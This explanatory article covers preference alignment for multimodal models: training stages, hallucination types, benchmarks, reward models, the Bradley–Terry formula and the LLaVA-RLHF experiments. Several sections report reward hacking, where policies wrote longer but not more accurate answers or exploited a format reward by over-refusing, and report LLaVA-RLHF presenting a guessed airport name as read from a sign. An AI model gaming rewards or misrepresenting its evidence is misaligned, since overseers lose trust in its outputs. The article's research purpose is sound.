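# Preference alignment for large multimodal models: reducing hallucination and refining behaviour after instruction tuning

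## What is preference alignment, and where does it come in a multimodal model's training?

Preference alignment is a training stage in which an AI model learns from comparisons between two answers to the same request, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training raises the probability of answers like the better one relative to answers like the worse one. Developers first used the method on text chatbots. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it to large multimodal models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. Much of the literature calls these multimodal large language models or vision-language models. The main aim of applying it to them has been to reduce hallucination, meaning statements that the image does not support. Preference alignment comes late in training, after the model has learned to connect images with words and follow instructions.

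### The parts of the model and how it produces an answer

Most large multimodal models join an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, to a language model, which produces the text. A connector between them converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models*, compare the encoder to eyes and the language model to a brain. LLaVA, a 2023 open model that much of the early research built on, uses a single linear layer to connect the CLIP image encoder to the Vicuna language model. Newer models often keep this design but use different components. Qwen3-VL has a SigLIP-2 encoder, a small neural network as connector and a Qwen3 language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The connector is usually far smaller than the other two parts. In the earlier Qwen-VL, it had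 about 0.08 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 1.9 billion in the encoder and 7.7 billion in the language model.

The encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each. The connector reshapes these vectors to match the ones that stand for words inside the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL places the patch vectors in the language model's input like the vectors of any other token (a word or a piece of a word). Some connectors first compress the picture into a smaller set of vectors.

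The language model uses the image vectors, the question and the answer so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the answer and repeats the step until the model produces a token that marks the end. No step in this loop checks the finished sentence against the image. The word "pedestrian" may be probable after "Waiting at the traffic lights is a" based on the text alone. Researchers call such expectations from text the model's language prior. Once "pedestrian" is in the answer, it becomes part of the input, so the next tokens may well describe a coat and an umbrella.

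*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that replace the three-part design with a single network that processes image and text together from the start, but it finds that a dedicated vision encoder is still the dominant approach. Preference alignment can be used with either design because it works on the probabilities of answers.

### Three stages of training

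Developers usually start with an encoder and a language model that have each been trained already, and join them by pretraining on image-text pairs. The pairs are mostly pictures from the web with the short descriptions that site owners attached to them. These captions are often wrong, but there are a great many of them. One public collection, LAION-5B, holds 5.9 billion pairs. The model learns to predict the caption from the image, and in the common recipe only the connector changes while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the connector alone on 67 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on about a trillion more. This stage can teach the model which visual features go with which words, as well as a good deal about the world. After this stage alone, a model can caption a picture but is poor at doing what a user asks.

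Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on examples that each consist of an image, an instruction and an answer. The model learns to reproduce the answer token by token. LLaVA's set had 158,000 examples: 23,000 descriptions, 58,000 conversations and 77,000 reasoning questions. GPT-4 wrote them from captions and object coordinates, without access to the pictures. From such data a model can learn to address the question, keep to a format and hold a conversation. But *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) states that an objective built on imitation cannot fully measure whether an answer is preferred, or faithful to the evidence.

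Preference alignment adds the missing contrast by training on answers that a person or a model has compared or corrected. This can teach a model which of two answers to favour when it could already produce either. Researchers disagree about whether it can also improve what a model extracts from the picture. The datasets are small compared with those of the earlier stages. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, collected 10,000 human comparisons for $3,000. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, used 1,400 corrected answers. VLFeedback, which used GPT-4V instead of people to judge answers, has 380,000 comparisons.

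The last stage is still small in some recent models, including those that use it for purposes other than preference alignment. *LoopVL* (2026) reports 16.81 billion tokens of instruction tuning and 6 million of reinforcement learning, a ratio of about 2,800 to one. Some developers skip the stage. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observed that the leading multimodal models of the time had rarely gone through rigorous alignment and typically stopped at instruction tuning. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists reinforcement learning as the usual final step but leaves it for future work.

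### What counts as a hallucination

Take an invented photograph of an empty street. Two grey cars stand at the left kerb in front of a row of closed shops; one shop has a sign that reads BAKERY, and there are traffic lights at the corner. A model that describes a pedestrian at the lights has hallucinated an object. It could also get wrong what is really there:

- an attribute, by calling the cars red;
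- a number, by counting three of them;
- a position, by putting them on the right;
- an action, by having one of them drive off;
- text, by reading the sign as BANK.

Researchers classify these errors differently. In *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) use only three classes, which are category (a wrong or nonexistent object), attribute (including number and action) and relation (including position). Yu and colleagues use finer classes. When their annotators corrected answers from Muffin, an open model from 2023, 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes and 5.3% actions. Such errors were common at the time even in the strongest models. In the same study, human checkers found at least one hallucination in 45.9% of GPT-4V's answers and 61.0% of LLaVA-1.5's.

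A question can also lead to the error by assuming something that isn't in the image. Asked what the pedestrian is wearing in an image without one, a model may answer "a dark coat" instead of saying that there is no pedestrian. Sun and colleagues report that LLaVA, asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle in a photograph, answered that the rider was a woman, though nobody was riding it.

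Leaving something out is a different failure from hallucinating. Omitting the traffic lights from a description does not add a hallucination, but it lowers coverage, the share of the objects in an image that an answer mentions. Bai and colleagues note that hallucination researchers have given omissions less attention, partly because human judges mind them less than false statements. Omissions still matter here because a model can avoid many errors by writing less.

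### From a judgment to a training signal

Most preference alignment uses data made up of preference pairs. Each pair consists of an image, a question and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. If the question asks for a description of the street image, the chosen answer might be "Two grey cars stand on an empty street outside a row of closed shops." The rejected answer might be the same sentence with "while a pedestrian waits at the traffic lights" added at the end.

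An annotator can produce such a pair by choosing between two of the model's answers. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to prefer the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to judge by helpfulness only when neither answer contained any. The annotator can instead correct the false parts of a single answer, which makes the original the rejected answer and the corrected version the chosen one. Yu and colleagues used this method in RLHF-V, where annotators corrected an average of 2.65 segments per answer.

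Either way, the pair records which answer people preferred but not why. Their standard shows in what they choose or correct, and nobody has to write it down as a rule for the model. This lets annotators convey preferences that would be hard to spell out, but the model may learn the wrong ones. In the street example, the chosen answer omits the invented pedestrian, but it is also shorter and omits the traffic lights, which are really there. The pair doesn't show which of these differences decided the choice.

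The classic way to train on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a reward model, usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model modified to output a single number. Developers train it on the pairs until it tends to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The model they want to improve, called the policy, then generates answers for a larger set of images and questions. The reward model scores these answers, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable.

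An unconstrained policy may learn to write answers that score well without being better, a failure known as reward hacking. Sun and colleagues saw this in their first experiments, where a policy trained with an ordinary reward model learned to write longer answers but not more accurate ones. One constraint uses the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The training program compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the tokens the policy writes, then subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the difference. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty lets the policy drop the pedestrian while discouraging it from abandoning the language it learned earlier, but it cannot correct a reward model that scores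 the wrong thing.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but still measures every change against the reference model.

### What the main tests count

Six tests recur in this research. They count different things, so a model can improve on one and stand still on another.

- CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), gives the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image and, in a second version, the share of captions or sentences with at least one such object.
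- Object HalBench makes the same two counts on detailed descriptions of photographs from COCO, a public collection with labelled objects.
- POPE, from Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asks yes/no questions about whether an object is present; for half of them the right answer is no.
- MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open questions, and GPT-4 scores each reply by comparing it with a human answer and a list of what the image contains.
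- AMBER, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, measures both invented objects and coverage in descriptions of 1,004 images, and adds yes/no questions on existence, attributes and relations.
- MHumanEval, from Yu and colleagues, has people mark the hallucinated parts of answers to 146 prompts and name the type of error.

The street example shows why an evaluation should measure coverage as well as count invented objects. Suppose annotators list six objects in the photograph: street, cars, shops, sign, traffic lights and pavement. The rejected answer mentions five objects, one of which, the pedestrian, is invented, so its error share is 20% and it covers four of the six real objects. The chosen answer has an error share of zero but covers only three, and CHAIR alone would show the drop in errors without the loss of coverage.

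### From 2023 to the present

Training on human judgments of multimodal models' answers began in August 2023. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) had annotators mark accurate and inaccurate passages in 16,000 image descriptions by InstructBLIP, an open model of that year. They then tuned the model with a variant of DPO that raises the probability of accurate passages and lowers that of inaccurate ones, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. A month later, Sun and colleagues introduced LLaVA-RLHF, the first large multimodal model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. RLHF-V followed in December. Training the Muffin model on its 1,400 corrections cut the share of answers with object hallucinations from 33.6% to 21.9%, as counted by human labellers.

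DPO soon became the usual choice. It is an offline method, so the preference pairs are ready before training starts and the model need not generate new responses during training. The 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues lists more than a dozen multimodal systems that used the standard DPO formula, and others that modified it. One of the modified versions, mDPO, added a term to discourage the model from ignoring the image. AI models also took over part of the judging, with GPT-4V used for Silkie and an open model for RLAIF-V. Human labelling grew as well, and the MM-RLHF project gathered 120,000 detailed human preference pairs.

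A fixed set of preference pairs becomes outdated during training, as the policy's answers grow less like those in the set. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) traces how this mismatch led researchers to refresh the pairs between rounds of training, and how online methods then returned in a form that needed less compute. In an online method, the policy generates new answers throughout training and receives scores for them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the best known of the newer online methods, scores several answers to the same prompt and rewards each based on how it compares with the others.

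Some developers now use offline and online training in sequence. After instruction tuning, *InternVL3.5* (2025) applies an offline step of mixed preference optimization, which combines several training objectives, and then an online step without a reference model. The paper's reason is that offline training is more efficient but usually has a lower performance ceiling. The purpose of the stage has also widened, since InternVL3.5 uses it mainly to improve reasoning. *Beyond Saying Less* points out that GRPO and related methods typically give one reward to the whole answer, which is a drawback for reducing hallucination because the hallucinated part may be a few words in an otherwise accurate description.

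## What problems does instruction tuning leave behind, and why not fix them with better examples?

After instruction tuning, a model can follow a request but still describes things that are not in the picture. Some of these errors come from faulty training examples, and developers can reduce them by writing better examples. Others come from the way the model learns, and would remain even if every example were accurate.

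### Why the errors survive

The early instruction sets contained errors. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's examples without seeing the pictures, so it sometimes added details that were not there, and Sun and colleagues report that an automatic filter could not easily remove the faulty examples. Yu and colleagues argue that pretraining on faulty web captions also teaches the model to hallucinate. The instruction sets were unbalanced, too. Bai and colleagues point out that most examples concern things that are in the image and few ask about something absent, so models tend to answer yes to any question.

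Accurate examples can cause hallucinations too. An annotator describes what a person can see, but the model has only the encoder's output, which may be missing small details. The smaller of the two LLaVA-RLHF models received its images at 256 by 256 pixels. Suppose the BAKERY sign in the street photograph is illegible at that size. The training answer still mentions a bakery, and the model can match it only by learning that a shop in such a street is fairly likely to be one. Over thousands of examples, this trains the model to state plausible details whether or not it can see them. Removing false statements from the data would not help, because the example contains none. Sun and colleagues credit this explanation to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and do not test it. Bai and colleagues say it is still an open question how much detail the examples should contain. Some researchers think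 the descriptions go beyond what models can perceive, while others think they say too little about positions, attributes and minor objects.

The training objective adds a further difficulty. For each example, instruction tuning minimises

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | image, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is token number t of the given answer. The loss falls as the model gives that token more probability. Every other token must then lose some, since the probabilities add up to one, but the loss treats all the others alike. If the given answer is "two grey cars", then "silver" and "red" are equally wrong, although one is nearly right and the other is false. Xu (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift*, describes the result as an objective with no explicit penalty for hallucination. The formula also conditions each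 token on the correct beginning of the answer, so the model gets no practice at continuing after a mistake of its own.

A preference pair can supply the missing signal by marking "red" as the worse answer. Evidence that this helps comes from text models. In *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025), DPO improved factual accuracy more than supervised training did, even with less data.

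Another cause is random cropping, which developers often apply to training pictures to add variety while leaving the text unchanged. If a crop removes the traffic lights from the street photograph, the example trains the model to mention lights that it cannot see. When Yu and colleagues trained a version of RLHF-V with cropping, 59.6% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 55.5% without cropping. However, object errors were lower with cropping (18.5% against 21.9%), which does not fit this explanation well. Position errors were higher (13.7% against 7.5%), perhaps because a crop can also move an object from the left of the picture to the middle. The test had only 146 prompts, so the overall difference is six answers. Cropping also lowered accuracy on VQAv2, a much larger set of short questions about photographs, from 80.0% to 77.1%.

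### The pull of a familiar scene

The language prior would cause errors even with clean data and careful cropping. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, observe that models hallucinate even when the image encoder and the language model each perform well on their own. They gave LLaVA-1.5 a picture of a knife and a plate and had it complete a sentence that began by mentioning the knife. When they added moderate noise to the picture, "fork" became more probable than "plate". Knives and forks often appear together in text and photographs, and the model relied on that association as the visual evidence weakened.

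Yu and colleagues measured the effect on Object HalBench. They chose four scenes (living room, kitchen, bathroom and street) and listed the ten most frequent objects in each. Then they compared how often a model invented those objects across all test images with how often it did so in images of that scene. The table gives averages over the four scenes and the proportional rise, which is calculated from their figures.

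| Model | All images | Within the scene | Rise in points | Proportional rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.8% | 31.0% | 9.2 | 42% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 18.3% | 23.5% | 5.2 | 28% |
| GPT-4V | 5.7% | 10.8% | 5.0 | 88% |
| RLHF-V | 3.9% | 5.6% | 1.7 | 43% |

The largest jump was in living rooms, where LLaVA-1.5's rate went from 25.2% to 41.8%. Yu and colleagues conclude from RLHF-V's small rise that human corrections teach a model the limits of reasonable generalisation, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. RLHF-V hallucinates these objects much less often in every kind of image, so its rate rises by fewer percentage points in familiar scenes, even though the proportional increase is about the same as LLaVA-1.5's. The corrections may therefore have made the model less likely to name any doubtful object without weakening the association between object and scene. Comparing RLHF-V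 with Muffin, the model it was trained from, would be stronger evidence, but Yu and colleagues give no figures for Muffin.

Scene expectations can also make a model overlook objects. *ORIC* (2025) tests models on objects that don't fit their surroundings well, such as a large vehicle at a baseball field. In these settings, models both miss objects that are present and report ones that are absent.

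### How far better examples go

Yu and colleagues also tried the simplest remedy, training on accurate answers. They fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, whose answers come from human annotators. This reduced the number of answers containing a hallucination in the human evaluation from 109 of 146 (74.7%) to 95 (65.1%). The full RLHF-V recipe, which adds training on corrected answers, reduced it to 81 (55.5%), so the VQAv2 fine-tuning gave half of the total reduction.

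The two halves were made up of different errors. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 cut the share of answers with wrong numbers from 26.0% to 17.1%, possibly because VQAv2 includes many counting questions. It did not reduce object errors (33.6% before, 34.3% after) or position errors (16.4% before, 17.1% after). The full recipe reduced object errors to 21.9% and position errors to 7.5%. No run in this comparison used the corrections without VQAv2, so their effect alone is unclear.

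Sun and colleagues made a bigger change to the instruction data, adding 122,000 items based on human annotations (yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions) to 98,000 of LLaVA's conversations. The smaller model's accuracy on MMBench, a set of 2,974 multiple-choice questions about perception and reasoning, rose from 38.7% to 52.1%. Its score on MMHal-Bench, which runs from 0 to 6, rose only from 1.3 to 1.8. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that better instruction data improves a model's abilities more than its agreement with human preferences.

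Reinforcement learning added less on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test, than better examples did, which account for more than half of the total gain. The full method raised the score from 1.8 to 2.1, while a version with an ordinary reward model left it at 1.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning applied to the model trained on the original instruction data reached 1.4. Reinforcement learning helped more on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to open questions, raising the score from 86.3 to 94.1.

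A higher score on MMHal-Bench can be misleading. In the same experiments, the model scored 2.0 on that benchmark when only VQAv2 was added, better than with all three kinds of data, but its LLaVA-Bench score fell from 81.0 to 30.4. It had probably learned to answer in a word or two. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench.

Trying to filter out bad examples achieved little. Sun and colleagues used their reward model to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's data, then trained a new model on each remaining set. LLaVA-Bench scores rose from 81.0 to between 81.2 and 81.8, and scores on the other tests barely changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that filtering gives the model no negative feedback on its own errors, but also that their reward model may have been too weak to find the bad examples, in which case a better filter might have done more.

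Adding examples about things absent from the image had mixed results. LRV, a model trained on 400,000 GPT-4-written examples that included such cases, invented objects in 32.3% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, compared with 63.0% for LLaVA. In the human evaluation by Yu and colleagues, however, 82.9% of LRV's answers contained some kind of hallucination, slightly more than LLaVA's 80.8%. LRV's answers were also the least informative of any model they tested.

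Imitation and preference training can also work together. The method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) first trains the model to imitate corrected answers and then applies DPO. The paper calls the imitation step the most critical element.

### False premises in older and newer models

Sun and colleagues asked LLaVA about a motorcycle rider who was not in the image. Better instruction data only changed the model's answer from a woman to a man. After reinforcement learning, the model answered that the motorcycle was parked and that the image gave too little information, but it still discussed the rider's possible gender.

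In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) separated this fault from poor visual perception. For each of several thousand photographs, they chose an object that was present, a random absent object, and an absent object that usually accompanies the things in the picture. They asked models whether each object was present, then asked about a detail of the likely but absent object, such as the logo on a baseball cap when the batter was not wearing one.

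LLaVA-1.5 recognised 94.9% of the objects that were present. It correctly denied 89.2% of the random absent objects but only 58.5% of the likely ones, and it rejected the false premise in 5.9% of cases. So the model often had enough visual information to answer correctly when asked directly, but still accepted a false premise when the question contained one.

Newer models do better, with Qwen2-VL rejecting 58.0% of the false premises, Qwen2.5-VL 64.4% and Qwen3-VL 81.6%. Their training sets are larger and more carefully prepared than LLaVA-1.5's, but their encoders and language models also differ, so the improvement cannot be attributed to instruction data alone. Khayatan and colleagues left Qwen3-VL out of their main comparison because its developers had trained it much more heavily after pretraining. Progress has also been uneven, as Qwen2.5-VL was slightly worse than Qwen2-VL at denying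 likely objects (80.7% against 85.3%), and InternVL3.5 scored about 69%.

Preference training can target the problem directly. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 20,000 preference pairs, many of them about false premises, and the rate at which it rejected such premises rose from 5.9% to 84.7%. But the share of objects present that it recognised fell from 94.9% to 84.3%. The content of the pairs mattered a great deal. SENTINEL, another preference method, cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with invented objects from 53% to 9%, but the model still accepted false premises just as often.

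Some developers still reserve hallucination data for the later stage. After instruction tuning, *MindGPT-4ov* (2025) applies reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then uses human preference data and examples built to provoke hallucinations.

### Admitting ignorance and writing useful answers

An instruction-tuned model may also guess when it should reply that it lacks the information. In Xu's example, a user asks how many pages a photographed book has. The supervised model gave a number, while the preference-trained version replied that the picture did not show this.

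Supervised examples can teach such restraint, but with a drawback. In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 a large set of factual questions about clear pictures, ten times each. They counted a fact as known if the model was right at least seven times. They then built training examples in which the model answers what it knows and says "I don't know" to the rest. This deals with the annotator problem because the examples depend on what this model can answer.

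Before training, the smaller model answered 45.8% of the test questions correctly and properly admitted ignorance on 1.8%. Supervised training raised the admissions to 32.7% but cut the correct answers to 34.4%, because the model refused many questions it could have answered. DPO raised the correct answers to 51.9% but the admissions to only 5.5%. If both count as truthful, supervised training scored higher, with 67.1% against DPO's 57.4%. When the prompt included a few worked examples, two other preference methods scored 67.3% and 66.5%, compared with 64.4% for supervised training. These questions test knowledge about what a picture shows rather than the ability to see it, so the results may not apply to illegible signs or hidden objects.

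Style is harder to capture in a single example answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that instruction tuning already teaches conventions such as answer length and format. But several good answers to the same question may differ in length and detail, and imitation doesn't teach the model which one people prefer. For *M2-omni* (2025), annotators therefore chose between two answers based on relevance, fluency, richness of content and format. Training on such choices can also make answers less accurate. The longer answers that Sun and colleagues got from reinforcement learning tended to contain more hallucinations, so they added a length penalty.

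### Why preference alignment comes second

One reason preference alignment usually follows instruction tuning is that it needs answers worth comparing. A model fresh from pretraining may respond to a question with a caption, and if both answers in a pair miss the question, choosing between them provides little information about accuracy or style. After instruction tuning, the model can produce a good answer on one attempt and a flawed one on the next. Some developers deliberately look for problems that produce such mixed results. In *MMVistaReason* (2026), about 84% of the problems in the reinforcement learning data for reasoning were ones that the instruction-tuned model solved in three to five of eight attempts.

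The second reason is that the instruction-tuned model typically serves as the reference, as Yin and colleagues describe, so the policy stays close to a model that can already hold a conversation and recognise common objects. If the reference could not follow instructions, the KL penalty would discourage the policy from learning to follow them. Xu divides training this way, using a large supervised set for recognising objects and reading text, then 50,000 to 120,000 preference pairs that target known weaknesses.

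Work on text models supports the same conclusion. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open text model, calls for supervised training to provide stable answer formats, broad task coverage, and enough skill with long conversations that rewards can refine behaviour instead of teaching it from scratch, all before reinforcement learning starts. In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), supervised training helped pretrained models more, while DPO helped instruction-tuned models more.

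Not every method needs supervised training first. In *Insights into Alignment* (2024), DPO did worse when supervised training was skipped, but two related methods, KTO and CPO, performed comparably on a test of conversation. Adding a preference stage after supervised training doesn't always help, either. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares text models that different teams trained on data they had built themselves. One team's supervised model beat the starting model on 64% of the team's own prompts and lost on 2%. Adding DPO made almost no further difference, with 12% wins, 10% losses and mostly ties. For another team, the version with DPO beat the version without it by 40% to 22% on prompts written by the other teams.

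## How does a reward model turn people's choices into training?

The reward model scores answers in place of the annotators during reinforcement learning, when the policy generates far more answers than people could compare. Sun and colleagues had 10,000 human comparisons for LLaVA-RLHF, but the policy generated more than 250,000 answers during training, and only the reward model scored them. If the reward model has learned the annotators' preferences incorrectly, the policy learns the same errors.

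### What a choice between two answers reveals

The single preference pair in the street example could not show whether accuracy or brevity decided the choice. Thousands of pairs can show this if they vary enough. If people choose accurate answers of any length, only accuracy predicts their choices. But if the accurate answers are nearly always shorter, a reward model can fit the choices almost as well by favouring short answers.

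In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a small scoring layer to a frozen Qwen3-VL model and trained it to score human captions above model-written captions of the same images. The layer then picked the better answer in only 36% of the pairs in the Multimodal RewardBench test, where guessing gives 50%. When it chose among several captions, it favoured those with more hallucinations. The human captions differed from the others in length and style as well as accuracy, and the training rewarded all of these differences. The results improved to between 65.9% and 73.3% with pairs in which the rejected caption was mostly an edited copy of the chosen one, with a red fence turned blue, for instance.

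### From choices to scores

The usual link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the description without the pedestrian scores 1.2 and the one with the pedestrian scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose the first about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, because only the difference counts. A score therefore has no fixed meaning, and comparing scores across questions can be misleading.

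To train the reward model, developers minimise the following loss, averaged over all the preference pairs:

loss = − log sigmoid(r(image, question, chosen) − r(image, question, rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first description and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second. The strength of the correction is proportional to the prediction's error, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely separates. If annotators split 73 to 27 over pairs of a certain kind, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1, and greater disagreement makes the best gap smaller.

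In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The aim is to maximise the average, over the answers that the policy writes, of

r(image, question, answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

Here π(answer) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, and π_ref(answer) is the probability under the reference model. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the second term is the KL penalty. The constant β sets the penalty's weight, and Sun and colleagues used 0.1. At that value, an answer 100 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses about 0.46 points. Replacing the description that scores 0.2 with the one that scores 1.2 gains a full point, more than the penalty takes away.

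### How Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF

To collect the comparisons, Sun and colleagues took conversations they had kept out of instruction tuning and had the instruction-tuned model write new versions of the last answer, with enough randomness to make the versions differ. They told crowdworkers to put honesty before helpfulness, but not how to weigh one error against another. In one worked example, one description of a crowded street invents an Apple store and some vehicles, while the other invents a man with an umbrella. The example marks the second as better. Annotators had to judge for themselves whether one large invention outweighs two small ones, and the reward model was trained on those judgments.

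Another worked example, which compares two answers about a sleeping cat, contradicts itself. The label marks the first answer as having fewer hallucinations, but the explanation below it calls the second answer factual and points out an error in the first about the position of the cat's paws.

Sun and colleagues built the reward model from the larger, 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, adding a new output layer that converts the last token's vector into a score. The reward model could therefore already relate text to images to some extent, which it could hardly have learned from 10,000 comparisons alone. A single score covered both honesty and helpfulness, although Sun and colleagues considered a separate honesty score for later work.

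They then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO also used a value model, which predicted the final score from each point in an answer. PPO made tokens more probable when the answer scored above the prediction and less probable when it scored below, while limiting how much each update could change the policy. Training took about 500 steps. The questions came from 50,000 LLaVA conversations and from 22,000 multiple-choice and yes/no items with known answers. Sun and colleagues used only the first question of each conversation, to keep existing hallucinations out of the context.

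### How the policy exploited the reward model

The reward model had much the same weakness as the policy it was meant to correct. If a model of this type cannot read the BAKERY sign, a reward model built from it probably cannot tell whether an answer quotes the sign correctly. It can still respond to fluency, detail and length, which would explain why ordinary RLHF made the answers longer but no more accurate.

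Sun and colleagues' results for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter policy show the effect. All four versions used the same improved instruction data. Of the three tests, only MMHal-Bench targets hallucination.

| Training after instruction tuning | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Plain RLHF | 7 billion | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
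| Plain RLHF | 13 billion | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Factually augmented RLHF | 13 billion | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

The larger reward model accounts for most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench, but it did not improve results on MMHal-Bench, and the policy did worse on MMBench. LLaVA-Bench is also poor at detecting this kind of reward hacking. Its judge, GPT-4, compares each answer with one from a text-only version of GPT-4, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges may favour longer answers.

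To address this, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model information that it could not reliably get from the picture, a method they called factually augmented RLHF. For images from COCO, they supplied five captions written by people, and for some of the multiple-choice questions, three written explanations of the correct answer. If none of the five captions for the street photograph mentions a pedestrian, the reward model can count that as evidence against an answer that does, even if it cannot see the corner clearly. They trained this version on the same comparisons with the extra text attached, and supplied the text again whenever it scored the policy's answers. The policy never received the captions.

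Fixed rules also adjusted the score. On questions with a known answer, a correct reply earned 2 points and a wrong one earned nothing. An answer that broke off before the end lost 8 points. The length adjustment depended on the type of question. An answer of 224 tokens, a quarter of the maximum, lost 2.5 points on a general question and 10 points on a request for a detailed description. On complex reasoning questions the published coefficient has the opposite sign, so an answer of the same length would have earned about 0.6 points. This bonus may explain part of the gain on complex reasoning in LLaVA-Bench, which was the largest on that benchmark, from 95.0 to 109.5.

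Sun and colleagues did not test the captions and the rules separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the higher MMHal-Bench score. For this benchmark, GPT-4 gives 0 to 2 points to an answer with a hallucination and 3 to 6 points to one without, with more points in each range for more informative answers. Reinforcement learning did not lower the share of answers with a hallucination, which was 67% before and 68% after for the smaller model, and 55% before and 57% after for the larger one. The higher scores therefore came from more informative answers.

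An example that Sun and colleagues chose to illustrate greater helpfulness has the same problem. Asked where a photograph was taken, LLaVA answered that it was at an airport, and the model with better instruction data said it was the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that a large sign in the background gave the airport's name. The reference answer infers only that the airport is in Houston, from the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". Houston has two commercial airports, so the slogan does not identify which one is in the picture. LLaVA-RLHF may have guessed right, since George Bush Intercontinental is the larger. But nothing in the reference answer supports its claim about the sign, which makes a guess look like something the model had read.

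The same question appears among the examples that show GPT-4 how to score MMHal-Bench. In that example, an answer that says the exact location cannot be determined counts as free of hallucination. By that standard, the cautious answer was acceptable and the more specific one was doubtful, but people asked to favour helpful answers could easily choose the specific one.

Larger and newer models can exploit a weak reward too. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used automatic rewards, rather than a model of human preferences, to train Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. As this reward rose, a much larger judge model rated the smallest model's answers lower. The 32-billion-parameter model exploited the reward less often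 than the 2-billion-parameter model (18.3% of answers compared with 42.6%), but the judge still rated 54.9% of its answers worse than before reinforcement learning.

Adding a check against reference answers helped, much as the captions did in LLaVA-RLHF. At 32 billion parameters, the share of answers that exploited the reward fell to 11.9%, and average quality rose slightly. But when Yao and colleagues added a keyword check for visual evidence, the 2-billion-parameter model exploited the reward slightly more often (27.7%, up from 25.5%), since a policy can mention the right objects without having detected them in the image.

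### Reward models that explain their scores

A single number also leaves out the annotator's reasons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to keep them in *MM-RLHF*. More than 50 annotators spent two months on answers to about 30,000 questions, producing the project's 120,000 comparisons. They rated each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers overall and wrote down why. Annotating a question that called for a long answer took more than eight minutes on average.

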